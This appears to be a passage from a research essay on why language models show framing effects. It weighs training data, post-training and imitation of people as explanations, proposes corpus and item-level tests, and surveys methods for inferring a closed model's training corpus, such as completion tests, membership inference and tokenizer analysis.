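The results also count against another version of the post-training explanation, in which models learned to hedge whenever a user mentions failure. When the chance of success was 20%, loss wording made the models 0.79 points more confident in their own recommendations, and their answers supported a concrete course of action more strongly because they advised more firmly against taking the risk. Loss wording made them slightly less confident, by 0.14 points, only when the chance of success was 80%.

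The gradient doesn't yet support or weaken the other two explanations. Imitation predicts it only if people show the same gradient. The information explanation predicts it if writers who mention an "80% chance of failure" oppose the plan much more often than writers who mention a "20% chance of success", and if this gap narrows as success becomes more likely. Researchers can measure whether these conditions hold.

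### Other tests, and whether their wordings are equivalent

The largest shift comes from a voting problem. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave two versions of it to 82 models from 11 families. In the individual version, every living human must choose A or B. The model survives if it chooses A, but dies if it chooses B and less than 50% of people do the same. In the group version, those who chose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times, for a total of 3,280 responses. Models chose B 4.3% of the time in the individual version and 68.8% of the time in the group version.

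Wang and Zhang describe the versions as logically equivalent, and the outcomes do match except in an exact tie, which the group version leaves undefined. But only the individual version states that choosing A guarantees the reader's survival, and only the group version states that everyone can survive. A reader has to infer the rest. The problem is therefore closer to emphasis framing than to a pair like "60% will" and "40% will not". The results show that models respond strongly to what a prompt states outright, but they are weaker evidence about equivalent frames. They are also less evidence than the number of responses suggests, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.1, at which a model mostly gives the same response to the same prompt.

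Lim and colleagues illustrate framing with two equivalent sentences, "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A". Another of their pairs, "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men", isn't equivalent, because a person could believe one without the other. This matters less in their main test, where the text never gives enough information to answer and "unknown" is correct however the question is worded. A model that follows a stereotype more often under one wording is therefore making more mistakes there, even if the wordings aren't equivalent. For disability, gender identity and race, answers leaned further towards stereotypes under negative wording in 23 of 24 combinations of model and category.

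*Framing QA*, by Kim, Bean and colleagues, varies the wording of its questions in several ways. "Is this a courts question?" and "This is a courts question, right?" are equivalent. "This is not a courts question, correct?" concerns the same fact, but a bare "no" to it is ambiguous in English. "Is this a consumer question?" is about a different category, and other versions add a reason that favours one answer. On multiple-choice questions, the nine models answered between 48.0% and 60.3% of individual questions correctly, but got every version of a case right in only 1.4% to 35.2% of cases. On yes-or-no questions, no model got every version of any case right. The models are therefore inconsistent, but much of the inconsistency comes from wordings that are not equivalent.

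The negation audit by Elkins and Chun is the exception to the general agreement between models. Changing "They should" to "They should not" raised apparent support for the action from 25% to 34% among commercial models from the United States, but lowered it from 37% to 21% among models from China. The groups differed most on particular dilemmas, such as one in which a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. Support for firing rose from 50% to 88% in the American group and fell from 48% to 25% in the Chinese group. Across all 16 models, pairs of models gave matching answers 73% of the time under "should" and 59% under "should not".

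"Should" and "should not" are not strict opposites, but that would not explain why the two groups of models moved in different directions. The training data might, since developers in the two countries may use different mixtures of languages and sources. Elkins and Chun warn against this interpretation because the models also differ in size and in how the researchers ran them.

### Why agreement does not identify the cause

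All seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested rated actions as riskier when the wording was in terms of losses. Shared pretraining text could produce this agreement, but so could several other things.

All these models learned to predict the next piece of text, which rewards using any cue that improves the prediction. Two models could train on entirely different documents and still learn the same association if the writers had similar habits. The developers also use similar post-training methods, and annotators at different companies may prefer the same kind of warning.

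A model can also pick up a framing effect from an earlier model, if the earlier model's advice ends up on the web or a developer deliberately trains on it. The effect would then come from the later model's training data, but a search of human writing would not reveal the source. It might have begun with the preferences of another company's annotators.

Bayes' rule shows how much agreement can contribute. Let H₁ be the explanation that shared pretraining text causes the shift, H₂ the explanation that similar post-training causes it, and D the observation that all seven models shift in the same direction. Then

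P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The left side is the odds between the two explanations after seeing the result, and the last term is the odds before. The first term on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours one explanation over the other. Suppose the chance that all seven models shift towards higher risk is 90% under either explanation. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so seeing that result doesn't change the odds.

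The same observation is strong evidence against coincidence. If each model were equally likely to shift up or down, independently of the others, the probability of all seven shifting up would be (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. The result is about 115 times more likely under either shared cause than under coincidence, so it supports similar post-training as much as it supports the data explanation. People who say that agreement between models supports the data explanation may be thinking of the comparison with coincidence.

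Shared web text may predict agreement somewhat better than similar post-training does. If the chance of agreement were 90% under the first explanation and 60% under the second, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and even odds would become 60 to 40 in favor of shared text. Justifying those figures would require explaining why similar post-training should produce less agreement than similar web text, which is not obvious given how closely developers follow one another's methods.

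### How similar models are on other tasks

Models also agree on tasks that have nothing to do with framing. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models only on questions both got wrong, because accurate models are bound to agree on the right answers. On a leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

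On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by only about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Most of the similarity therefore also existed between models from different companies. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

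Agreement above the level expected from random choice is weak evidence of shared training data, though, because a plausible wrong answer will attract both models and people even if they haven't seen the same documents. Matching errors therefore show that models are not independent of one another, but not that shared documents are the reason.

The choice of baseline matters even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper lists overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons.

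Part of this correlation comes from the way the error is defined, because every model's forecast has the same outcome subtracted from it. Take two forecasters who pick probabilities at random, without regard to the event or to each other. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, their variance is 0.0625. The correlation between the two sets of errors is then

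0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8

So two forecasters with nothing in common can have errors that correlate as strongly as those of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Real models do not forecast at random, but a high error correlation does not by itself show that they make the same mistakes. A better measure would compare forecasts only among questions that had the same outcome.

The same problem arises in a dispute about creative writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the responses formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The 50 most similar responses to a given prompt came from about eight different models on average.

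Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor, the river, in 80.5% of responses, and many rare ones. The weaver appeared in 13.6%. They also objected that Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. They instead paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs passed the original threshold for strong similarity. The original same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remained.

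Neither paper collected metaphors from people, so it is hard to say what the models' frequent use of the river metaphor shows. The river is an old and common image, and human writers might have used it often too. Tests of framing need a comparable baseline for how much agreement to expect from any sensible reader of the same two prompts.

### How many independent models seven models are worth

Similar models provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a researcher measures how much the risk rating of each of n models rises on each decision, and that the rises for any two models have the same variance σ² and correlate at r across decisions. The average over the n models then has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average over m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

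m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With seven models and a correlation of 0.6, this is 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.6) = 7/4.6, or about 1.5. For estimating how models in general respond, the seven provide about as much information as 1.5 independent models would.

Adding more models with the same correlation barely helps. Even with 82 models, as in Wang and Zhang's study, the effective number stays below its limit of 1/r, which is 1.67. If the correlation were 0.2, the effective number for seven models would be about 3.2, so a tester gains more from choosing dissimilar models than from adding similar ones.

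The figure of 0.6 is an assumption, but a plausible one. When 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, Kim, Garg and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of typical models from different companies. They calculated the errors by subtracting the same human ratings from every model's ratings, so some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings. The correlation between framing effects in different models could be higher or lower, and a researcher could calculate it directly from the models' answers to the same decisions.

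The formula also affects the argument from likelihoods. If each model's result favoured the shared-text explanation by a factor of 1.5, seven independent results would favour it by 1.5⁷, or about 17. Seven results that correlate at 0.6 would favour it by a factor closer to 2.

### Confounding by release date

Differences between models released at different times are hard to attribute to training data, because the models differ in other ways too. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, changed its recommendation far less often than GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. Sonnet's training data may have contained fewer one-sided statements of probability, or more explanations of the framing effect. But many newer models also reason more before they answer, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, inexpensive model even when it was new.

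Training data, post-training and reasoning have all changed together, so any feature that has become more common over time will be associated with any behaviour that has changed over time. König and colleagues give an example from research on efficiency. Newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, partly because developers increasingly adjusted their training data to resemble the benchmark tasks. Architectures changed over the same period, so comparing older and newer models can overstate how much the newer architectures improved efficiency.

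A researcher can adjust for a confounder only after measuring it. Developers rarely publish their training data mixture, and many don't disclose model size either. Even with full records, seven models are too few to separate the effects of data, size, post-training and reasoning. Pooling more families would give a larger sample, but König and colleagues point out that the same change can have different effects in different families, so the pooled average may not describe any one of them.

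Release date can produce agreement as well as differences. Models from the same year are likely to have been trained on similar copies of the web and on text written by the same earlier models, with similar post-training methods. A test of only the latest models is therefore likely to find high agreement for several reasons at once.

König and colleagues describe a partial remedy that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for benchmark scores. Before comparing the models in their sample, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained them all further on task-relevant data to even out their preparation. Researchers could do the same for framing by training open-weight models of different ages on a common set of decisions in which the advice stays the same across frames. If the older and newer models then had equal framing gaps, the earlier difference would seem to come from preparation. König and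 colleagues caution that this method measures how easily a model adapts rather than what pretraining did.

### Which patterns would separate the explanations

Counting how many models show an effect discards most of the information in their answers. A researcher could keep more of it by building a profile for each model that records how much loss wording raised its risk rating on each of the 240 decisions. Comparing the profiles would then show whether the same decisions produce large rises in different models.

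Random variation makes two profiles look less alike than they are. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a profile's reliability is its correlation with a repeat measurement of itself. If two models' profiles correlate at 0.4 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.4/√(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.8. Risk ratings are safer to use than changed recommendations, because some decisions lie near the line between "yes" and "uncertain" for every model, and any small shift will change the recommendation.

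*Framing QA* gives some reason to expect distinctive profiles. In one of the paper's comparisons, Llama 3.1 70B answered every version correctly for 40% of the multiple-choice cases. This would almost never have happened if its errors were spread at random over the different versions of a case. The model was reliable on some cases and unreliable on others, and knowing whether other models struggled with the same ones would be informative.

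Similar profiles would still need an explanation. If the effect comes from pretraining text, the largest shifts should occur on topics where writers' conclusions depend most on their wording. If it comes from annotators who reward warnings, the largest shifts should occur where the possible harm is most serious, whatever writers on that topic usually do. A good test would compare a surgical decision that writers discuss even-handedly with a minor purchase that they discuss in very one-sided terms. The shift should be larger for the purchase if pretraining text is the cause, and larger for the surgery if the annotators are.

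Differences between model families can rule out some explanations. In the voting problem, the share of responses choosing B rose between versions by 10 percentage points for the DeepSeek models and by 100 points for the Mistral models. A cause equally strong in all models, such as the next-word objective, could not produce that difference by itself. However, each of these families had only three models, so one unusual model could change a family's figure considerably.

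Zhang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. The three OpenAI models had the three largest rises in risk rating. If developers made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 35. This suggests that something specific to OpenAI strengthens the effect, which counts against an explanation based only on web text that all developers share. Either OpenAI's pretraining mixture or its post-training could be responsible. GPT-4o-mini's rise was also well above GPT-4.1-mini's, so OpenAI's models don't all share the cause to the same degree.

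The best evidence comes from comparing models whose training data differs in known ways. If two models have the same architecture, size and post-training but different pretraining text, a difference in their framing gaps points to the text. If two chat models come from the same base model but learned from different instruction data, a difference points to post-training. Researchers can combine the two comparisons through cross-tuning, which means fine-tuning each of two pretrained models on the other's instruction data. Closed models rarely come with the records needed for these comparisons, so researchers mostly have to use open models.

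## Comparison with human choices and human writing

If models learn framing effects by imitating people, the effect must pass from people's choices into text, and from text into the model. Experiments with human participants let us compare the model's choices with people's. To examine the step in between, we can compare the model with a body of text, which can differ considerably from people's choices because most choices are never written down.

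### Average effects in people and models

The simplest comparison is between the average framing gaps of models and people, and the result depends heavily on which people. In the original disease problem, the share choosing the sure option was 50 points lower under loss wording than under gain wording. This is near the middle of the 27 to 79 point range that Chandramouli and Gernand found in six models without notes. They also gave their four original scenarios to 198 students, who could read up to four notes. In decisions where a student had read at most one note, 69% chose the safe option under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. The gap was 19 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 30. So the models look about as sensitive as people in the original disease problem and more sensitive than the students.

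The students' gap is also hard to interpret because they always saw the gain-worded outbreak and reserve fund scenarios first, and the loss-worded storm and wildfire scenarios last. The different topics or fatigue could explain part of the gap. Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare its size with the models' gaps.

Even in a fair comparison, matching averages would be weak evidence of imitation, because very different patterns can have the same average. Suppose framing shifts people's choices by 40 points on medical decisions and not at all on financial ones, while a model shows the reverse. Over an equal mix of the two, people and the model would both average 20 points.

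Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They fitted the choices with a formula that includes a number for attitude to risk, where 1 is neutral and lower values are more cautious. That number was 0.87 for people and between 0.79 and 0.93 for seven leading models. These values are similar, but across all the ways of presenting the gambles, no leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's choices. The similarity also depends on the formula, since another version gave a value of 0.04 for people.

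In the same study, gain and loss versions changed the choices of conversational models considerably more than those of people, while reasoning models barely reacted. The study's measure complicates this result because it counts a chooser as consistent if it picks an option under gains as often as it rejects that option under losses. A chooser should do that if the loss version turns each possible win into an equal loss, so the two versions probably describe different outcomes, such as winning $100 and losing $100, rather than the same outcome in different words.

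Ge and colleagues also complicate the comparison by treating people as one group but each model as an individual. In a group, opposite reactions cancel out. If a change of wording moves 30 people in 100 from the safe option to the gamble and 20 the other way, the group's share shifts by only 10 points, although half the people changed their choice. Much less cancelling can occur among ten answers from one model, so some of the models' extra sensitivity could come from how it was calculated.

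### Matching item by item

An item-by-item match is stronger evidence, because a model that reacts for unrelated reasons is unlikely to react to the same items as people. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) tested for such a match with a dataset called WildFrame. The dataset starts with 1,000 sentences from Amazon reviews, half clearly positive and half clearly negative. GPT-4 added a clause with the opposite slant to each, so that "I won the highest prize", for example, would become "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people judged whether each new sentence was positive or negative overall, and the sentence's score, from 0 to 5, was the number who sided with the added clause.

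Eleven models judged the same sentences, and their answers all correlated with the human scores. The correlation was lowest for GPT-3.5, at 0.52, followed by GPT-4o at 0.57. For the newer GPT-5-mini it was 0.61, so human scores account for about 37% of the variation in its answers. Some of the rest is noise in the human scores, which are based on only five votes per sentence. A useful benchmark would be how well five people's votes predict those of another five.

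People and ten of the eleven models (all but GPT-4o) changed their verdict more often when the added clause was positive. This shared asymmetry could by itself raise the correlations between people and models if the calculation pools the positive and negative sentences. Calculating the correlations separately for each group would be a stricter test.

GPT-5-mini's disagreements with unanimous annotators followed a pattern. People read "I love it! But it's too expensive" as praise with a minor complaint, while the model labeled it negative. When a sentence described something terrible and then mentioned resilience or growth, people often accepted the hopeful ending, but the model still labeled the sentence negative. A model that had simply learned people's reactions should not differ from them so systematically.

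Crowd workers sometimes use chatbots to do their work, which would make people and models look more alike than they are. To check for this, Lior and colleagues had eight graduate students label 160 sentences without access to a chatbot. The students agreed with the models about 2 percentage points more often than with the other human annotators, so the resemblance does not seem to depend on workers who used chatbots.

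WildFrame adds a clause that states a new fact, so its frames are not equivalent. The correlations show that models weigh good news against bad news somewhat as people do. They are weaker evidence about how models treat pairs such as "60% will" and "40% will not", which state the same fact.

### Biases that people lack

A model can also have a bias that people do not have, which is clearer evidence against simple imitation than a bias of a different size. Imitation can still produce a larger bias than people have, because a model that nearly always gives its most likely answer can turn a modest human tendency into a large one, but this amplification cannot create a tendency that people lack.

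In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 people from the United States on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. A preregistered study with another 474 people found the same preference and also varied the wording of the questions. Most models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice changed when the question asked about the opposite action. People did not show this bias. Both results held in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

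404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the meeting to help? Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? Answering "no" to both is a contradiction because these are the only two options, whereas rejecting both "should" and "should not" can be coherent. A model that copied people's choices would have no reason to contradict itself in this way.

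But the bias may have little to do with moral judgement. An answer of "no" is a verdict, a word and often the second option on the page, and a model could favour it for any of these reasons. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them by independently varying the direction of the question, the order of the options and the labels on the answers. Across 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models showed almost no bias when the question was reversed, even though they favoured one verdict. When the models gave their decisions in free text and another model transcribed them, the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with a separate graded measure of each model's view.

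An apparent match between models and people can also depend on how the test presents its options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work on whether models share people's moral preferences. They found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers substantially, and concluded that the earlier findings did not hold. Researchers comparing models with people should therefore vary the labels and order of the options for both.

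Models could still have learned a preference for the word "no" from text. People in an experiment may answer "yes" and "no" evenly, while people who give advice online write "no" more often. The finding by Cheung and colleagues is evidence against the idea that models imitate people's choices, but researchers would have to examine what people write to learn whether it is also evidence against imitation of their writing.

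### Why writing differs from choices

According to *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026), models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in their training data. Those patterns are a poor record of what usually happens, a mismatch linguists call reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that a corpus is more likely to mention "a person dying" than "a person breathing", because people seldom write down the obvious.

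Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, studied the effect of reporting bias on models through the colours of everyday objects. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana", since a writer has more reason to mention a colour when it is unusual. For 521 objects, the researchers had human judgements of the typical colour and counts of how often each colour word came before the object's name in the books. They then asked models to complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and recorded the probability the models gave to each of eleven colours.

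Choosing the colour with the highest count gave the right answer for 36.3% of the objects. Small models did about as well: GPT-2 scored 36.1%, and RoBERTa, which ranked green first for bananas, scored 37.6%. The largest version of Google's PaLM reached 64.9% after seeing five solved examples. On the 198 objects with a single typical colour, this model was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the counts.

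The correlations changed with size in the same way. For the smallest PaLM model, with 8 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.62 with the book counts and 0.53 with human judgements. For the model with 540 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.66. So the larger model matched human judgements more closely than it matched the book counts, although it had learned only from text.

The larger model could still have learned typical colours from text alone. The books are not its training corpus, and Liu and colleagues counted only phrases of two or three words. Their count would not include a sentence like "bananas turn yellow as they ripen", but a model could learn the typical colour from it. A model can also learn to give a different colour for "most bananas" than for "a banana". Counts of neighbouring words may therefore miss what a large model learns from the same text.

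Colours may also be an easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, argues that a model can work out an unusual pairing of colour and object from its parts, because black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model needs examples of each, and captions rarely include them. Framing may be more like "before" than like colour if the effect of "10% die" depends on whether the subject is surgery, a vaccine or an expedition.

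Reporting bias could distort how text reflects framing in two ways. A patient whose operation went badly is more likely to write about it than one whose operation was uneventful, so text over-represents bad outcomes. Writers may also mention a death rate mainly when it is unusually high. Both would link death rates with warnings in text, even if people in an experiment reacted very little to the wording when the operation and its risk stayed the same.

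### Measuring the association in a corpus

To measure the association between frame and conclusion, a researcher needs an open corpus and a set of decisions, such as whether to have a particular operation. For each decision, the researcher collects passages that describe the same chance in either wording, such as "90% survive" or "10% die". The numbers have to match because passages about survival may otherwise concern safer operations. Passages that give both figures belong in a separate group. Retellings of framing experiments also need to be kept separate, because they would mix the association in ordinary writing with psychologists' descriptions of it.

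Someone then has to label each passage by its conclusion, such as whether it recommends the operation. The labeller should not see the sentence with the statistic. Otherwise a person might read a neutral passage as a warning because it mentions deaths, and a language model used as a labeller would add its own framing sensitivity to the data.

The table below gives invented figures for 400 passages about one operation.

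| Invented data | Recommends the operation | Does not recommend it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90% survive" | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| "10% die" | 80 | 120 | 200 |

In an invented set of passages, 70% of those with the survival wording come with a recommendation, compared with 40% of those with the death wording, a difference of 30 percentage points. But half of the passages are from hospital leaflets and half are from news reports, and the two sources differ in both their wording and their conclusions.

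| Invented data | Recommended with "90% survive" | Recommended with "10% die" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital leaflets | 120 of 150 (80%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 10 points |
| News reports | 20 of 50 (40%) | 45 of 150 (30%) | 10 points |

Within each genre the association is only 10 points. The other 20 points arise because leaflets use the survival wording more often and recommend the operation more often. A researcher would adjust for topic in the same way, for example by separating emergency operations from planned ones.

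The relevant figure depends on how clearly the prompt indicates its genre. If the prompt clearly resembles a leaflet, a good predictor would shift by 10 points, the association within leaflets. If the wording is the only clue to genre, a shift of the full 30 points would be reasonable. Both figures are worth testing against the model's answers.

With 400 passages, the 95% interval around the adjusted 10 points runs from just below zero to about 20. Halving its width would take about 1,600 passages for this one decision. Open corpora may not contain that many passages about rare decisions, which limits the method to common topics.

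### Comparing the association with a model's answers

The researcher repeats the measurement for many decisions and asks whether the model's framing gap is larger where the association is stronger. People's reactions should enter the same analysis, since they may follow the text too. A simple version is

mᵢ = b₀ + b₁aᵢ + b₂hᵢ + eᵢ

Here, i is a decision, mᵢ is the model's framing gap on it, aᵢ is the association in the corpus, and hᵢ is the gap among people who answer the same two prompts. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how much the model's gap rises with either aᵢ or hᵢ when the other is held fixed, b₀ is a constant, and eᵢ is the unexplained remainder.

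If b₁ is clearly positive and b₂ is near zero, the model follows what people write rather than how they choose. The reverse would mean that the model resembles people in a way the passages did not capture, as the largest PaLM did with colours. Decisions where people's writing and choices disagree are the most useful, because if aᵢ and hᵢ rise and fall together, no analysis can separate their effects. A researcher could look for such decisions in advance, for instance in subjects where people write mainly about disasters.

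Measuring how people respond to framing requires many participants. When opinion is evenly split, estimating the gap between two wordings to within 10 points takes about 190 people per wording. Covering the 240 decisions that Zhang and colleagues gave to seven models would take about 92,000 answers, or about 2,300 people answering 40 questions each. No one should answer both versions of a decision, because a person who notices the pair may try to be consistent.

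To check the result, researchers can replace each decision's association with that of another decision from the same field. If the association for knee surgery predicts the model's answers about heart surgery as well as heart surgery's own association does, the model may be responding to the general tone of medical writing. That would fit the explanation based on word associations better than one based on how writers discuss particular decisions.

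### What a match cannot show

A positive b₁ would be good evidence that the model's behaviour resembles the text, but the model might not have learned the behaviour from the text. If wording carries information about the speaker's view, people and models could both sensibly respond to that information, and both would respond most on the subjects where it is most reliable, which would produce the same resemblance.

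The seriousness of the possible harm could also produce a match between the corpus and the model. Writers may mention deaths and advise caution more often when a decision is dangerous, and annotators in post-training may reward warnings about the same dangers. The corpus would then predict the model's framing gaps even if the model had learned its caution entirely from the annotators. Adding a rating of seriousness to the equation would help only as far as the rating captures what annotators respond to.

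A b₁ near zero would not rule out the training text as the cause. The labels may be too noisy, the open corpus may differ from the one the developer used, or the model may have learned from longer passages that the search missed. In the colour study, the correlation with book counts was slightly weaker in larger versions of PaLM, even though all of the model's information about bananas came from text.

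## What outsiders can learn about a closed corpus

An open corpus may differ from the one a developer used, so anyone comparing a model with open text needs some idea of what the closed corpus contains. Outsiders can look for traces of it in the model's output and tokenizer, plant text on the web before training starts, or read the summaries of it that the law now requires developers to publish.

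### Completion tests for memorised passages

A completion test gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues with the original text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, give a rough limit on how often such a test would wrongly point to a text that the model never saw. If a tester tries |P| prompts, and each has |U| plausible continuations that are about equally likely, the false positive rate (FPR) is

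FPR ≲ |P| / |U|

With 100 prompts and a trillion plausible continuations, the chance of a coincidental match is one in ten billion. But "5 6 7 8" is almost the only plausible continuation of "1 2 3 4", so a model could complete that sequence without having memorized it. Testers therefore look for long, unpredictable passages, often about 50 tokens (words or word pieces), or two to three sentences.

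The most striking results come from open-weight models. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) used Meta's Llama 3 70B models to reconstruct all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens, with very high similarity to the original. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 models, and reports that Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appear to have memorised most of several books.

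Tests that require an exact match can miss memorised text. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the measured probability that the model would produce the exact passage was zero, but the probability that it would produce a version within five small edits was 86%.

The main weakness of completion tests is that they mostly detect text that appears many times in the corpus. Ma and colleagues recovered more of the popular books, probably because the training data contained more copies of them. A model that fails to complete a passage may still have seen it once or twice. Success doesn't show that the model trained on the book, because it can learn a famous passage from quotations.

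The disease problem is a good candidate for this test because many texts reprint it. If GPT-4.1 continued Tversky and Kahneman's wording, that would be good evidence that it had memorized the problem, but not that memorizing the problem widened its framing gap.

### Membership inference

Membership inference relies on subtler evidence. The tester measures how well the model predicts a text and concludes that the text was in the training data if the prediction is unusually good. To judge what is unusual, the tester has to know how well the same model would have predicted the text without training on it.

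Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that membership inference cannot prove that a text was in a large commercial model's training data, because nobody outside the developer can know the test's false positive rate. That rate is how often the test would flag the text across training runs that leave it out, and an outsider cannot carry out even one such run.

Testers have tried several substitutes, such as comparing the text with articles published after the model's cutoff date, which cannot be in its training data. But newer articles mention newer events, and the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem, but the developer may have collected articles from that source years earlier, in which case neither group is in the training data.

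Another substitute is to compare the published text with versions that the author could have published instead. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. But a model that had never trained on the novels would still predict the published version better, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles all mention Harry Potter. Similarly, a model trained without the 1981 paper on the disease problem would probably still predict "600 people" better than "700 people", because its training data would include other descriptions of the experiment.

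Membership tests also perform poorly where researchers can check the answers. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier work in which many such tests did little better than chance on models trained on the Pile, an open corpus. A positive result on a closed model might still be weak evidence, but researchers can't judge its strength without knowing the test's false positive rate.

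### Marked text published at random

A researcher who acts before training can avoid the problem of the unknown false positive rate. The researcher draws one meaningless string at random from a large set, hides it in a web page, and waits for the developer to train a model. The researcher then ranks every string in the set by how well the model predicts it. If the model did not train on the chosen string, that string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. So the chance that it ranks among the best k of N strings is at most

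FPR ≤ k / N

With 1,000 strings, the chosen one would reach the top ten by luck at most 1% of the time. This holds only if the model's training doesn't depend on the choice in any other way, so the string shouldn't contain anything people would want to quote.

A watermark instead spreads a signal through ordinary prose. A random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the text uses words from one list slightly more often than usual. According to Zhang, Das and colleagues, testers can detect the resulting bias in a trained model even when only 5% of its training text carries the watermark. A researcher with only a few web pages to watermark could not supply anywhere near 5% of a commercial corpus.

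Marked text gives the strongest statistical guarantee of these methods, but it cannot help with models that already exist. A developer's cleaning software may also remove hidden strings, so a negative result doesn't show that the developer left the page out of the training data.

In principle, the same approach could test whether a text influenced a model, as well as whether it was in the training data. A researcher could invent a hundred harmless board games and publish strategy guides for each, tossing a coin for each game to decide whether its guides recommend an opening more often after "wins 60% of the time" or after "fails to win 40% of the time". If a later model's framing gaps matched the coin tosses, the guides would be the cause. However, a few hundred pages may have no measurable effect on a model trained on a large part of the web.

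### The mix of sources behind a tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Many developers of closed models publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate their bills. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (roughly, characters) and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. The order of the merges therefore depends on what was in the sample.

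Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, work backwards from that order. They take open samples of each kind of text, such as English and computer code, and count the pairs in each. At every step, the pair that the tokenizer merged must have been at least as frequent in the whole mixture as any other pair:

α₁c₁(m) + α₂c₂(m) + … ≥ α₁c₁(p) + α₂c₂(p) + …

Here α₁ is the unknown share of the first kind of text, c₁(m) is how often the merged pair m occurs in a sample of that text, and p is any other pair.

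Suppose that, per 1,000 characters, "t" followed by "h" occurs 20 times in English and twice in code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs once in English and 12 times in code. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, the English share a must satisfy

20a + 2(1 − a) ≥ a + 12(1 − a)

so English makes up at least 34% of the mixture. Thousands of merges give many more such limits, and a computer finds the shares that violate them least.

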